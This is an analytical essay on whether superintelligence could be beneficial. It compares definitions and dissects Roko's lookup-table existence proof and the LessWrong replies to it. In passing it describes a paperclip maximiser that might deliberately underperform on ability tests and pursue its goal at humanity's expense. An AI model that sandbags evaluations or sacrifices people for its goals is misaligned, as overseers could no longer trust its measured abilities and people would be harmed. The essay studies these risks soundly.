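Doing well in simple environments raises an agent's score far more than doing well in complicated ones. Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and a weight of 1/8, and a complicated one with K = 10 and a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one scores about 0.113. An agent with those rewards swapped scores about 0.013.

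The formula does not depend on what the rewards are for. E includes simulated hospitals that reward healing and simulated hospitals that reward poisoning, and an agent with a very high score would do well in both kinds. The conception is therefore substantive, but it is incomplete as a definition of superintelligence because it sets no threshold score. Someone would have to add one, such as a score far above any human's.

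Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that people could use as a practical test, but no program can compute K for every environment, so testers can only estimate the score. The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that the formula measures performance in decision making but rejects this justification. The dispute matters to whether a high-scoring agent would be beneficial, because an agent could get a high score by solving simple puzzles and still run a real hospital badly.

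### Two definitions from the LessWrong discussion, and two from 2025

In the comments under *A Nonconstructive Existence Proof of Aligned Superintelligence* (2024), Roko, the LessWrong user who wrote the proof, defined a superintelligence as any computational process that achieves the best possible outcome for you. This makes superintelligence beneficial purely by definition. It also makes whether a program is a superintelligence depend on whose outcome is considered, though intelligence does not ordinarily vary in this way. If the best outcome for each of two neighbours is to own the same island, a program that gives it to one of them is a superintelligence for that person but not for the other.

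A commenter called mishka defined superintelligence differently, as beating humans "in all endeavours by miles". Roko asked how many humans it had to beat, and mishka answered ten billion. "All endeavours" includes improving the world. A machine that beats humanity at that is better able to improve the world, but it might have no inclination to. If mishka meant that the machine actually does more good than ten billion people, then good results are part of the definition.

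Recent usage is just as mixed. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement lists safety as a separate condition, so whether a superintelligence would be safe remains a substantive question, as it was for Good.

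In November 2025 Microsoft AI announced that it was working towards "humanist superintelligence", which its head, Mustafa Suleyman, described as highly advanced AI that always works in the service of people and humanity. By definition, then, a humanist superintelligence never turns against us. The adjective makes clear that this is a condition on one kind of superintelligence and leaves room for others, just as the term "benign tumour" doesn't imply that all tumours are benign. Suleyman also expects humanist superintelligence to be mostly specialised in particular domains and to operate within limits. Such a system could be very useful without exceeding people in virtually all domains, so a proof that it is possible might not apply to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

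### Hard cases

drocta's computer with a fast clock is the easiest case. A payroll program that runs a trillion times faster still only produces payslips, so it fails every definition that mentions abilities. Under Roko's definition it might pass, if fast payslips happened to be what the best outcome required.

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical superintelligence whose makers give it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It pursues that goal faithfully, using all the matter it can reach, including us. Some people object that anything so stupid can't be superintelligent. They may be using a different sense of intelligence. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has, from general intelligence, which includes reflecting on which goals to have. But refusing to call the machine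 a superintelligence because it isn't wise doesn't make it less dangerous, and we can still ask whether anyone could build a beneficial machine with the same abilities.

The paperclip maximiser's score under Legg and Hutter's formula is less obvious, because the formula measures how much reward an agent collects from its environment, and this machine pursues paperclips instead. It would earn a high score if it expected that to lead to more paperclips, and it might deliberately do badly if it expected a low score to help. An ability test measures what a system does during the test, so testers need some reason to think it was trying to do well.

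Ned Block described the third case in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When the tester types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line from it. It would pass any one-hour test of conversation, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. No one could build it, because an hour's typing might run to 10,000 keystrokes, and with 100 keys there are 10^20,000 possible sequences. Only a small share of these are sensible, but that is still far too many to store in an observable universe of around 10^80 atoms. The idea of such a machine still seems consistent.

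Block's machine gives the answers that its programmers thought of, so it isn't better than people at anything but speed and stamina. Suppose that the stored replies were far better than any human could write, and that they covered actions as well as conversation. Under definitions based only on performance, this list would count as a superintelligence. A long enough list could match the Legg-Hutter score of any given agent as closely as desired. Anyone who shares Block's intuition that such a machine is no more intelligent than a toaster has to add a condition about how the machine arrives at its answers.

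| Definition | Are good goals or results included? | Paperclip maximiser | Stored list of superhuman replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | Counts | Counts, if only performance matters |
| Bostrom, early | Only if "wisdom" includes good goals | Depends on "wisdom" | Depends on "wisdom" and "smarter" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | Counts | Counts |
| Legg and Hutter, with a pass mark | No | Counts if it tries to earn the rewards | Counts |
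| Beats ten billion humans at everything | No, if it is about ability | Counts | Counts |
| Achieves the best outcome for you | Yes | Does not count, unless you want only paperclips | Counts if it achieves that outcome |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Counts | Counts |
| Microsoft AI's "humanist superintelligence" | Yes | Does not count | Counts only if it always serves people |

### Is doing nothing a skill?

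Roko and mishka argued at length over the phrase "better at everything". It began when mishka suggested that a machine which bound itself never to explore changes to its own design would not really be a superintelligence, since even humans change themselves when they see something to gain. Roko replied that this contradicted mishka's definition, because a machine that is better than humans at everything must be better both at doing AI research and at *not* doing it, and so must be able to do none for the whole lifetime of the universe.

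mishka accepted part of this. A system far more capable than people should also be better at refraining from using its capabilities. Later, Roko pressed the point further and argued that a superintelligence would have to be "super-good at being impotent", if that was what the situation required. mishka refused to go that far. Being powerless is a limitation, and nobody can be better at it. A machine that permanently disabled itself would stop being more capable than people and so stop being a superintelligence. Roko answered that if a machine is worse than a human at permanently disabling itself, there is a task at which it is subhuman. mishka then agreed that it could disable itself, but thought that doing so would make things worse.

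Here mishka seems to be right about powerlessness and Roko about restraint. "Not doing AI research" can't be an item in an ability test, because a stone, which has no abilities, never does AI research and would get full marks. Refraining from something, however, requires the opportunity to do it, as when a gambler walks past an open casino. A very capable machine might well be better than people at refraining, for instance because nobody could trick it or wear it down. But whether it would choose to refrain depends on its goals, and being better than ten billion humans at everything doesn't determine what those goals are.

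Roko also complained that mishka's definition assumes that every problem has a single degree of difficulty. The complaint has some merit, because some tasks conflict. A machine may be able to keep a secret or to tell everyone, but it can't do both at once. "Better at everything" therefore makes sense only as a claim about what a machine could do if it tried each task separately.

### Standards of benefit

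To call a system beneficial, we have to compare the world with the system to something else, and writers disagree about what. There are four standards that come up often:

- **The best attainable outcome.** The system brings about something that no available alternative would improve on. This is very demanding. A machine that cured every cancer would fail if it could have cured heart disease as well. In a different way it is undemanding, because the best attainable outcome may be dreadful. If an asteroid is going to hit whatever anyone does, a machine can meet the standard while most people die.
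- **No worse than without the system.** mishka proposed a version of this, on which a system is aligned if it "does not make things notably worse".
- **What people would want on reflection.** The system brings about what people would choose if they knew more and had thought for longer. Someone who applies this has to decide whose reflections count, how much they learn, and how to combine their answers. One commenter on Roko's proof would ask a representative sample of simulated people, give less weight to those who were drunk, ill or fanatical, and then take a fair average.
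- **A score on a given utility function.** The system does well if its actions have high expected utility. This is the most precise standard, but it measures benefit only if the function does. A function that counts paperclips is a perfectly good utility function.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, raise a more basic objection that utility functions put every part of a person's life on one scale and allow any part to be traded for any other. On some Kantian views, respect for people means that certain interests must not be traded for other benefits. If a machine took away your freedom of speech and paid you handsomely, your score might rise, but Kantians would say that the machine had wronged you.

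London and Heidari prefer a standard based on what people are able to do and be. They take it from the work of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A person i has resources x, personal characteristics c and social circumstances s. A way of using the resources is a function f, and it gives the person a set of "functionings" b, meaning things they manage to do or be:

b = f(x; s, c)

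A two-storey house is a resource that its owner can turn into safe shelter while their legs are strong. As their legs weaken with age, they may no longer be able to do so, though the house hasn't changed. A person's freedom is the set of all the ways of living they could achieve by choosing among the resources and uses open to them, and giving them more resources doesn't always enlarge that set. Everyone has a claim to a basic minimum in each separate area of life. Beyond that, a system benefits people meaningfully if it helps them pursue plans that matter to them, while helping someone reach a trivial goal more quickly is a trivial benefit. London and Heidari do not count help as meaningful assistance if the system deceives, coerces or exploits the person to achieve it.

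They also point out that developers use the word "beneficial" loosely. Roughly half of published ethical AI frameworks don't mention producing benefit, and some that do would count the profits from selling a system as a benefit, even if the system doesn't work. So a standard of benefit has to specify who is supposed to benefit.

"Beneficial" should also cover more than a single moment. mishka objected that Roko's proof was about reaching a good state, whereas people want a process that stays good indefinitely. A sceptic might believe that every future with a superintelligence carries a large chance of some terrible event, and that some futures without a superintelligence don't. This is a clear way to state the impossibility claim, which could hold even if a superintelligence could make life wonderful for a short time.

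### The inert machine

Weak standards are easy to meet by doing nothing. A machine that could outthink all of humanity but never acted or spoke would leave the world no worse off, apart from the electricity it used. It would meet the standard of making things no worse, however difficult alignment turned out to be.

mishka reached a similar conclusion and welcomed it. If a superintelligence is better than people at refraining, and if "aligned" means only not making things notably worse, then the claim that aligned superintelligence is impossible "looks wrong". mishka called this an informal theorem and went back to upvote Roko's post, while still disliking the method of the original proof. As an answer to someone who thinks that every possible superintelligence must cause a catastrophe, it has some force. It doesn't answer someone who doubts that a superintelligence could do any good. Another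 commenter wrote that an aligned superintelligence that does nothing is not technically a contradiction, but "clearly nobody would in practice be satisfied with that".

Under a stricter standard, a machine is beneficial only if the world is better off with it than without it. The inert machine fails this standard, but it would pass if it kept one plant alive by watering it every day. People who ask whether superintelligence could be good for humanity have a large improvement in mind, and it should come from the machine's unusual abilities. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* includes this in its account of success, which requires that people become able to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from the superintelligent agents themselves. In the same discussion, drocta suggested that an aligned superintelligence might have to produce the good outcome and not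 merely "be around at the same time".

Capability and benefit also have to belong to the same system at the same time. The existence of powerful hydrogen bombs and beneficial vaccines doesn't show that anything is both powerful and beneficial. Timing matters too. Suppose a machine can outthink everyone on Monday but does nothing that day. On Monday night it deletes all of itself except a simple program for scheduling vaccinations, and on Tuesday the program saves ten thousand lives. We could say that this machine was a superintelligence and that it was beneficial, but it was never both at once. This is why mishka's remark about self-disabling machines matters. A system that becomes safe by ceasing to be a superintelligence isn't an example of a safe superintelligence.

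### Preferences that don't add up

Most standards of benefit rely at some point on what people want. One commenter told Roko that this was a problem because human preferences are incoherent and there may be no general way to resolve the conflicts. The commenter quoted the AI researcher Richard Ngo's remark that "there's no canonical way to scale me up". Ngo could reach many different opinions after a thousand years of reflection, depending on what he read first, and none of those possible later selves would represent him better than the others.

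Groups pose a further difficulty, because majority preference may not identify a best outcome even when each member's preferences are coherent. Suppose a machine offers to build a village one thing. Ann ranks the options clinic, school, bridge. Bob ranks them school, bridge, clinic, and Cara ranks them bridge, clinic, school. Two of the three prefer the clinic to the school, two prefer the school to the bridge, and two prefer the bridge to the clinic. Whatever the machine builds, a majority would have preferred something else. A proof that begins "let M be the machine that brings about the best outcome" therefore assumes, without justification, that a best outcome exists.

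Roko replied that this "isn't really a problem with alignment". On this view, alignment means transmitting an ordering of preferences into a sequence of actions, and if people have no coherent ordering to transmit, the fault lies with the people. The commenter answered that the alignment problem has no meaning until someone resolves the incoherence. Roko responded that there can be an alignment problem without reference to human values, and gave the example of a task Yudkowsky had used to illustrate the difficulty of directing a powerful AI. In that task, the AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, without causing any disaster.

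The strawberry example shows that we can ask whether a machine is following an instruction without knowing what humanity wants. Roko can therefore separate alignment from the question of what to align with, and Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, likewise separate the technical problem from the normative one. But this separation doesn't fix Roko's own definition. "The best possible outcome for you" requires a ranking with a top, and a person whose preferences go round in a circle doesn't have one. *The self-unalignment problem* argues more generally that alignment is a relation between two systems, so what it means depends on what the human system is like.

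Incoherence is less of a problem for more modest standards. In the village, Ann, Bob and Cara would all rather have any of the three buildings than none, so they can agree that the machine would leave them better off even if they disagree about which building is best. But a modest standard can still fail if it checks each step separately. If the village already has a clinic, a majority will vote to replace it with a bridge, then the bridge with a school, and then the school with a clinic. Most people welcome each change, yet the village ends up where it started and has used up building materials. A standard can avoid this by comparing the whole process with what would have happened otherwise.

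Some writers would rather not use preferences as the standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more humans. Dale and Saad add that researchers who say "human preferences" may agree less than they think, because the term is flexible and people often leave its meaning to intuition. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to have quit, so two researchers who both want a machine to satisfy the smoker's preferences might disagree about whether it should provide the cigarette.

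### Ants who want to be looked after

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a problem that would remain even if everyone's preferences were coherent. A superintelligence may have options that we have never thought of and that our concepts fit badly. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans can't imagine, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Conitzer imagines that ants have aligned humans with the ants' interests. He assumes that the technical side works, so the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. He tells the story seven times, as the memoirs of seven humans with different kinds of alignment.

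In the first memoir, humans help the ants by building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never develop science, so when the ants start dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do and keep building bridges.

The next humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them beside the ants and kill the anteaters, usually before many ants die. Conitzer thinks that if the ants understood this, they would consider it worse than having no humans at all. But the ants cannot understand the idea of an anteater farm, even afterwards.

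Three memoirs then describe cautious arrangements that prevent anteater farms and also most of the good that humans could do:

- Humans may study whatever they like in their spare time, but when they act for the ants they stick to the familiar tasks. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies, and the colonies die.
- Humans may inform the ants but not intervene. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are. They can't explain infectious disease.
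- Humans may act on their scientific theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest. An antifungal is too far beyond anything that ants could understand, so the humans may not use one, and many colonies collapse.

In the sixth memoir, the ants' home is sacred and everything else is open to change. Humans fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy, all to protect ants on Earth. They can't take the ants with them, because altering an ant hill would violate the sacred concept, though the ants might have liked to live on other planets. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to see other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts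 that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that understood relativity would have to be very different from ants. If the Council gave up and simply maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be applying its own view of what is good for ants.

He concludes that the ants seem to have no completely satisfactory way to do it. This is a problem for two of the standards above. If the standard limits helpers to acts that the ants can recognise, the helpers can't achieve "the best attainable outcome", because the antifungal is better than anything the ants can recognise. "What people would want on reflection" may have no definite content if reflecting would turn us into something else.

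It is much weaker evidence against the possibility claim. The humans in the first memoir do benefit the ants, who get bridges and lose fewer ants to anteaters. The humans could have done far more for them, but Conitzer allows that people might settle for that lesser benefit. The ants could also have chosen a standard about results. "More living colonies ten years from now" uses only ideas that a fairly thoughtful ant could understand, and it would favour the antifungal even if the ants couldn't follow the chemistry. People often judge medicines this way. But a standard simple enough for the ants to state might also favour something as unwelcome to them as the farms, and they would have no concept they could use to rule it out.

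Conitzer's story also shows that definitions of superintelligence leave open how far it surpasses us. His argument is about AI that is to us roughly as we are to ants. But a system could be smarter than us in every field and still be only slightly beyond what a very talented person could reach in any one field after a lifetime of study. With effort and help, we could then usefully take part in its decisions, and we wouldn't be in the ants' position. Conitzer doubts that the gap would stay so small. Bostrom's phrase "greatly exceeds" covers both cases, but a proof about the smaller gap doesn't carry over to the larger one.

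One option is to let the superintelligence work out what counts as beneficial. If moral realism is true, that is, if there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on anyone's opinion, a superintelligence may be better than we are at discovering them. Conitzer asks whether we would accept the result if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity die out gradually and filling the universe with a society of lizards. A machine that did this would be good by the true moral standard, but few people would call it beneficial to them. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence could be beneficial has to say whether they mean morally good or good for people.

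### What a non-trivial claim needs

A claim about whether a superintelligence can be beneficial needs a test of ability and a standard of benefit, each defined without reference to the other, to be worth arguing about.

The ability test is a list of tasks with a pass mark, such as beating the best human teams at designing molecules, proving theorems, planning campaigns and predicting how people will react to news. Something with none of these abilities, such as a stone, should fail. Scoring the test shouldn't require anyone to judge whether the results were good for the world. This is possible even in medicine, where success means healthier patients, because testers can ask for a molecule that binds to a given protein, a skill as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor. The test may include knowledge of ethics, as long as it measures whether the machine knows what people consider wrong and not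 whether it cares.

A standard of benefit specifies who must gain, compared with what, by how much and for how long. One example is that, over the next fifty years, fewer than half as many children die as would have died without the system, and no country becomes poorer or less free. This standard makes no reference to intelligence, and mosquito nets could help meet it.

The ability test and the standard of benefit are independent if we can describe something that passes the first and fails the second, and something that does the reverse. The paperclip maximiser is an example of the former, and a very successful vaccination campaign is an example of the latter. If an author's definition rules out a machine like the paperclip maximiser because nothing harmful can count as a superintelligence, then the ability test already includes the standard of benefit.

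The claim is that there could be a system that passes the ability test throughout some period and meets the standard of benefit because of what it does with those abilities during that period. The inert machine, the plant-waterer, and the machine that passed the ability test on Monday but was useful only on Tuesday don't meet these conditions. A sceptic can understand the claim and still think it false.

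## The proof from a lookup table

Roko wrote *A Nonconstructive Existence Proof of Aligned Superintelligence* in September 2024, after seeing many people assert that an aligned superintelligence may be impossible even in principle. A nonconstructive existence proof argues that something exists or could exist without showing how to produce an example. Roko gave no example, but a commenter called Dearnaley sketched a design in reply.

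Nonconstructive proofs can be valid. Every game of chess ends after a limited number of moves if the players observe the rules on draws. In theory, then, someone could start from all the finished games and work backwards, marking each earlier position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. So there is a list with a best move for every position, and a player who used it would never lose from a position where a draw was available. Nobody has the list, because chess has far too many positions.

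Computer scientists call a list like this a lookup table. It gives an output for every possible input, with no further computation. Block's conversation machine and the system in Roko's proof are both lookup tables.

Roko published the proof on Substack and defended it on LessWrong. Put together from Roko's replies there and the passages that readers quoted, it has seven steps:

1. Only a finite amount of computation can ever take place in our universe.
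2. A superintelligence is a computational process, so every superintelligence is equivalent to some finite Boolean circuit.
3. A state of the world is reachable if a group of humans could in principle bring it about with their hands, voices and so on.
4. Each reachable state has a finite description, namely a list of instructions for producing it. So there are finitely many such states, and we can pick the most desirable.
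5. A lookup table can store the outputs that bring this state about.
6. A lookup table is a finite Boolean circuit.
7. So for any desirable state that a group of human advisers could reach, there is an AI that would also reach it.

Roko calls anything a superintelligence if it achieves the best possible outcome for you, so the AI in the last step is supposed to be aligned.

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates. Each gate takes in 1s and 0s and puts out a single 1 or 0. For example, one kind of gate puts out a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. The wires never loop back, so a signal gets through in a fixed number of steps.

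In step 4, Roko put the length of the instructions at no more than one bit per neuron in all the human brains on Earth. With 86 billion neurons in each of 8 billion brains, that is about 7 × 10^20 bits, enough to describe some 10^(2 × 10^20) states. This number is finite, and a finite collection has a best member as long as the ranking doesn't go in a circle, as the villagers' did.

### A table small enough to write out

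Suppose a village has a sluice that keeps out floods, and a machine that decides when to close it. The machine receives two bits and puts out one. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, one possible table is this:

| Is the river rising? | Is the tide coming in? | Close the sluice? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are four possible inputs, and a table can give 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible tables. If we name each table by its outputs from top to bottom, they run from 0000, which never closes the sluice, to 1111, which always does. Suppose the village does best if the sluice closes only when the river and the tide rise together. Then we want 0001, the table above. We can be sure it exists without asking an engineer, because the sixteen tables include every combination of outputs. We can also build this table as a circuit with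 a single gate.

These are steps 5 and 6 on a small scale, and both are sound. But nobody would call 0001 intelligent. We picked it because its answers keep the village dry, which is no evidence of intelligence. An enemy who wanted the village flooded could prove just as easily that 1110 exists.

The village might not even need the inputs. If people knew the tides and the weather for the coming year, they could list the dates on which to close the sluice and have a clockwork timer close it. Step 5 requires only that a table hold the outputs that bring about the desired state, so in a predictable enough world, the AI that Roko proves to exist could be a timer.

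### What 300 bits require

Real advisers respond to news, so suppose the table must too. If the machine gets one yes-or-no report a day, then after 300 days there are 2^300 possible sequences of reports, and the table needs a row for each.

| Input bits | Rows in each table | Possible tables with one output bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | about 10^(6 × 10^89) |

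A table for 300 bits would have about twenty billion rows for every one of the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe, yet 300 bits is only about 37 characters of ordinary text.

Nobody could fill in the rows either. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes on a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, estimates that a civilisation could do at least 10^85 operations with all the matter and energy it might gain by colonising space. At one operation per row, 10^85 operations would fill about one row in 200,000.

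Roko starts from the premise that the universe allows only a finite amount of computation, but the resulting table would be far too big for the universe if it responded to much news at all. Roko accepted in the comments that the table is a mathematical object, with "effectively infinitely fast compute". The table therefore reaches only the weakest of the four grades of possibility, consistency, as does the mill that runs without fuel.

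A machine doesn't have to store a table row by row. The rule "Close the sluice if three of the last five reports were bad" covers all 2^300 records in one line. But we can show by counting that very few tables have such a short cut. Take a circuit with 10^80 gates, one for every atom in the universe. Each gate has two inputs, so it must be one of the same sixteen tables, and each input comes from another gate or from one of the 300 bits. That allows at most about 2^(5 × 10^82) different circuits, but there are about 2^(2 × 10^90) tables. Almost all the tables therefore can't be computed by any circuit that could fit in the universe.

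The table we want might be one of the rare exceptions. Human brains respond sensibly to inputs of far more than 300 bits, yet fit inside skulls. Some very useful patterns of behaviour are therefore compact, but Roko's proof doesn't show that the best one is.

### Is the table a superintelligence?

drocta's main objection, that what is true of some computation need not be true of any superintelligence, applies to steps 2 and 6. Every superintelligence may be a finite circuit, and the table is one too, but that doesn't make the table a superintelligence. Roko's only answer was to define the word by the outcome, which makes the argument circular, like drocta's parody.

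This objection defeats the proof as it stands, and Roko's own account of the proof weakens it further. When another commenter worried about plans that people couldn't check, Roko replied that the aim was only to show that AIs can reach any state humans can, and that "it is fine if AIs can reach more states". But people who doubt that a superintelligence could be beneficial are worried about systems that can do more than humans, so an AI that only matches a group of human advisers is not a counterexample to their view.

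Step 3 can be read more generously, by counting states that people could reach by a fluke as reachable. A child could in principle type out the formula of a drug that no chemist would ever discover, since this only takes pressing the right keys in the right order. On this reading, the table can contain answers far better than any human could work out. Roko probably didn't intend this, because the conclusion is about what "human advisors" could achieve, and Roko limited it to outcomes that are "generically realizable", which presumably excludes flukes. The generous reading will still be useful in repairing the proof.

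### More functions than machines

drocta's other objection was about counting. Suppose that a region of space can be in N different states. Any machine in that region is part of one of those states, so the region has at most N ways to contain a machine. But there are 2^N ways to assign a yes or a no to each of the N states, and 2^N is always greater than N. With three states there are eight such functions, for instance. So some functions exist in mathematics although nothing in the region computes them.

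Roko replied that the proof didn't need a state that implements the function, because "the claim is merely that such a function exists". drocta answered that an aligned superintelligence is still impossible if such functions exist but nothing could implement any of them.

drocta is right, but the objection is a limited one. It doesn't show that the function we want is among those that no machine computes, and drocta didn't think that it was. What it shows is that Roko can't get from a function to a machine without another premise. If existence as a function were enough, nobody would have needed a proof, because nobody doubts that the sixteen sluice tables exist.

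Elsewhere in the discussion, Roko made the stronger claim that until the proof appeared, it was "a live possibility" that aligned superintelligence was logically impossible. If that was a live possibility before the proof, it remained one afterwards, because someone who thought that great intelligence and good results contradict each other could accept that every possible lookup table exists mathematically and still deny that any of them has both.

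### Safety only where there is no superintelligence

mishka thought that a circuit without loops was a poor model of what people want, which is a process that stays good indefinitely. Roko answered that one could run the same argument about processes instead of states.

Roko is right for any limited period, and the daily reports about the sluice already show how. Each row of the table can describe everything that has happened so far, with the next action as its output. The machine can then run the same circuit every day on a longer record, and its outputs steer a whole history, not just the final state. An unlimited period is harder because the record grows forever, but if step 1 is true, no machine can compute forever anyway.

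mishka had a better objection, which was the possibility that only futures without a superintelligence keep the chance of a terrible event small. Roko asked in return whether a team of sufficiently wise humans could produce a world where that chance is small. If they could, a lookup table could do the same. mishka doubted that they could, but allowed that it was logically possible. Someone might put a substance in the air and water that made everybody permanently stupid, for example. But in that case, mishka said, people wouldn't be producing safety. They would just be too powerless to do much damage. Roko said that an AI could be powerless too, and mishka replied that it would then not be a superintelligence, which led to their long dispute over what it means to be better at everything.

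mishka wins this exchange. On the view that Roko needs to refute, the danger comes with abilities that ordinary humans lack. A table that copies the behaviour of harmless humans also lacks those abilities, so its harmlessness is just what someone with that view would predict.

mishka also gave an example of how such a world might work. Suppose that some experiment in quantum gravity, the still unfinished theory that would join gravity to quantum physics, destroys everything nearby. A very advanced system might consider the experiment carefully, reach a reasonable estimate that it was safe, go ahead, and be unlucky. Less intelligent beings would survive because they could never build the apparatus. Roko insisted that even here, by the proof, there must be an AI that avoids the danger. mishka thought that there might be, but not because of the proof, and admitted that the story wasn't a counterexample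 to Roko's conclusion either.

The story shows that a superintelligence could cause a disaster while reasoning well, but it doesn't show that every superintelligence would. One might be too cautious to run the experiment, or might have no interest in gravity. To prove that a beneficial superintelligence is impossible, someone has to explain why every system that could destroy us would end up doing so.

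### Does the physics matter?

Much of the discussion was about step 1. Roko supported it with the Bekenstein bound, a limit in physics on how much information can fit into a region of a given size and energy. mishka answered that the bound limits storage in a finite volume, and that a machine that could keep spreading through space might store more. The bound also doesn't rule out machines that use something no program can reproduce, such as a physical random number generator. Roko conceded that infinite computation might make a difference, but didn't pursue the case because few people think it possible. The two then argued at length about whether quantum physics splits the world into many branches.

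mishka is right that step 1 isn't settled, but it doesn't matter much, because the proof doesn't need steps 1 and 2. To prove that there is an honest politician, you have to find one or show that there must be one, and it doesn't help to establish first that all politicians are mammals. In the same way, Roko needed one example of an aligned superintelligence, and a proof that every superintelligence is a circuit doesn't provide it. If some superintelligences turn out not to be circuits, Roko's table is no worse off.

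mishka made a more damaging point in passing. A proof is supposed to make us more confident of its conclusion. mishka already thought that superintelligence could go well, on informal grounds, and a derivation from doubtful assumptions about physics couldn't add anything to that.

### Heat and delay

A commenter called Anon User objected that a real machine affects the world in ways other than through its outputs. Its computation gives off heat, and it takes time, so the right answer may arrive too late. Roko had not shown that the sum of all these effects could be good.

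Roko replied that the table is a mathematical object, so it produces no heat and has no delay. Roko also argued that a compact program that roughly reproduces the table would easily fit in the world, think faster than human brains and emit less waste heat than a team of human advisers.

Anon User answered that side effects of any size make the problem refer to itself. Suppose a machine has to keep a store of vaccines at 5 degrees. The right setting for the cooler depends on how warm the store is, which depends partly on the machine's own heat, which depends on how much computing it does to find the setting. Some setting will probably work, but that has to be proved for the particular machine, because it doesn't follow from the fact that every combination of answers appears in some table.

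This objection succeeds against any conclusion about real machines. Roko abandons the claim about real machines in the first reply, and only asserts in the second that a suitable program exists. The energy target is also harder to meet than it sounds. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the brains of ten advisers use only about 200 watts. Physics may well allow a machine to do better, but that claim needs an argument.

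### In principle and in practice

Another commenter pointed out that Roko had used private definitions of "aligned" and "superintelligence", so people who call the combination impossible may mean something else. Roko replied, "I don't see how anyone could possibly argue with my definitions", but drocta had just done so. The commenter's objection succeeds for the same reason as drocta's first.

The commenter who worried about plans that people couldn't check raised a different objection, that groups of humans can do many things in principle that they can't do in practice. A superintelligence would come up with plans too complicated to check exhaustively, the commenter said, which is why people want it to be aligned in the first place. Roko replied that this was no problem for the argument, which is strictly correct, since the proof is about whether a suitable table exists and not about whether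 anybody could recognise it. The objection still matters because people would next need to pick out the right table. There are about 10^(6 × 10^89) tables with 300 input bits, and the proof doesn't help anyone choose among them.

### What the proof does show

Without the word "superintelligence", Roko's argument has a modest but sound conclusion. If people could bring about some result by responding to what they learn with certain words and movements, then some possible pattern of machine outputs would bring it about too. Advice doesn't have to lead to ruin simply because it comes from a machine, since the same words at the same moment have the same effects when the people who act on them don't know or care who wrote them.

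There are exceptions. For example, a group of humans could bring about a century in which nobody takes advice from a machine, but a machine adviser couldn't. Still, most of what people want from good advice, such as fewer floods or better medicines, doesn't depend on who gave it.

mishka agreed with this much at once and thought that it needed no circuits. A system far more capable than a group of humans could choose to imitate them, as precisely as necessary, and so reach whatever they would have reached. This argument has an advantage over Roko's, because the system in it is a superintelligence from the start. But it assumes that such a system is possible and could choose to behave like wise humans, which is close to what the doubters deny. Even if they grant it, the good that results owes nothing to the system's superior abilities. The world gets what a group of wise humans would have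 given it.

### A better version of the proof

The chess result suggests how to repair Roko's proof. We can define perfect play without asking whether it benefits anyone, and working backwards shows that some table plays perfectly. The proof needs a similar test of ability, chosen before we ask which table leads to the best outcome.

Suppose examiners write 10,000 questions in medicine, engineering and mathematics. Each has a correct answer that the examiners can check but no team of humans could find in a year. One question might ask for a molecule that blocks a given protein without blocking a thousand similar ones. A system passes if it gets 99 percent right. We then need one system that passes and also does good.

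Suppose two of the four inputs are exam questions and the other two are requests from a hospital. Passing the exam fixes two of the answers, which leaves four of the sixteen tables. If the hospital needs particular answers to its two requests, one table is left, and it satisfies both the examiners and the hospital. If the exam and the hospital required opposite answers to the same question, no table would be left. So ability and good results are incompatible for a lookup table only if every table that passes the exam does too much harm.

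That table is still a bit of a cheat, because it passes the exam with two of its rows and helps the hospital with the other two. A timer glued to a crib sheet would do the same. To make the good results depend on the abilities, let the hospital ask the exam questions. It asks for the molecule, the table supplies it, chemists make it, and patients who would have died recover. The argument now has two premises:

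- Enough of the exam questions have correct answers that are short enough to write down.
- For at least one set of outputs that passes the exam, people who receive those outputs end up better off, by a stated standard, than they would have been without the system.

A doubter could accept the first premise without having any opinion about superintelligence because, as with the child at the keyboard, the answer exists whether or not anyone could discover it. The disagreement is over the second premise, and there is evidence for it that doesn't depend on the conclusion. People have often been better off for receiving a much better molecule than they had before, as with penicillin. A doubter might reply that 10,000 such answers at once would be too much for any society to handle, or that somebody would turn them into weapons. These are reasons to worry about some exams and some ways of releasing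 the answers, but to defeat the premise they would have to hold for every exam that counts and every possible set of outputs, including one that releases the answers slowly and returns a blank when anyone asks about weapons.

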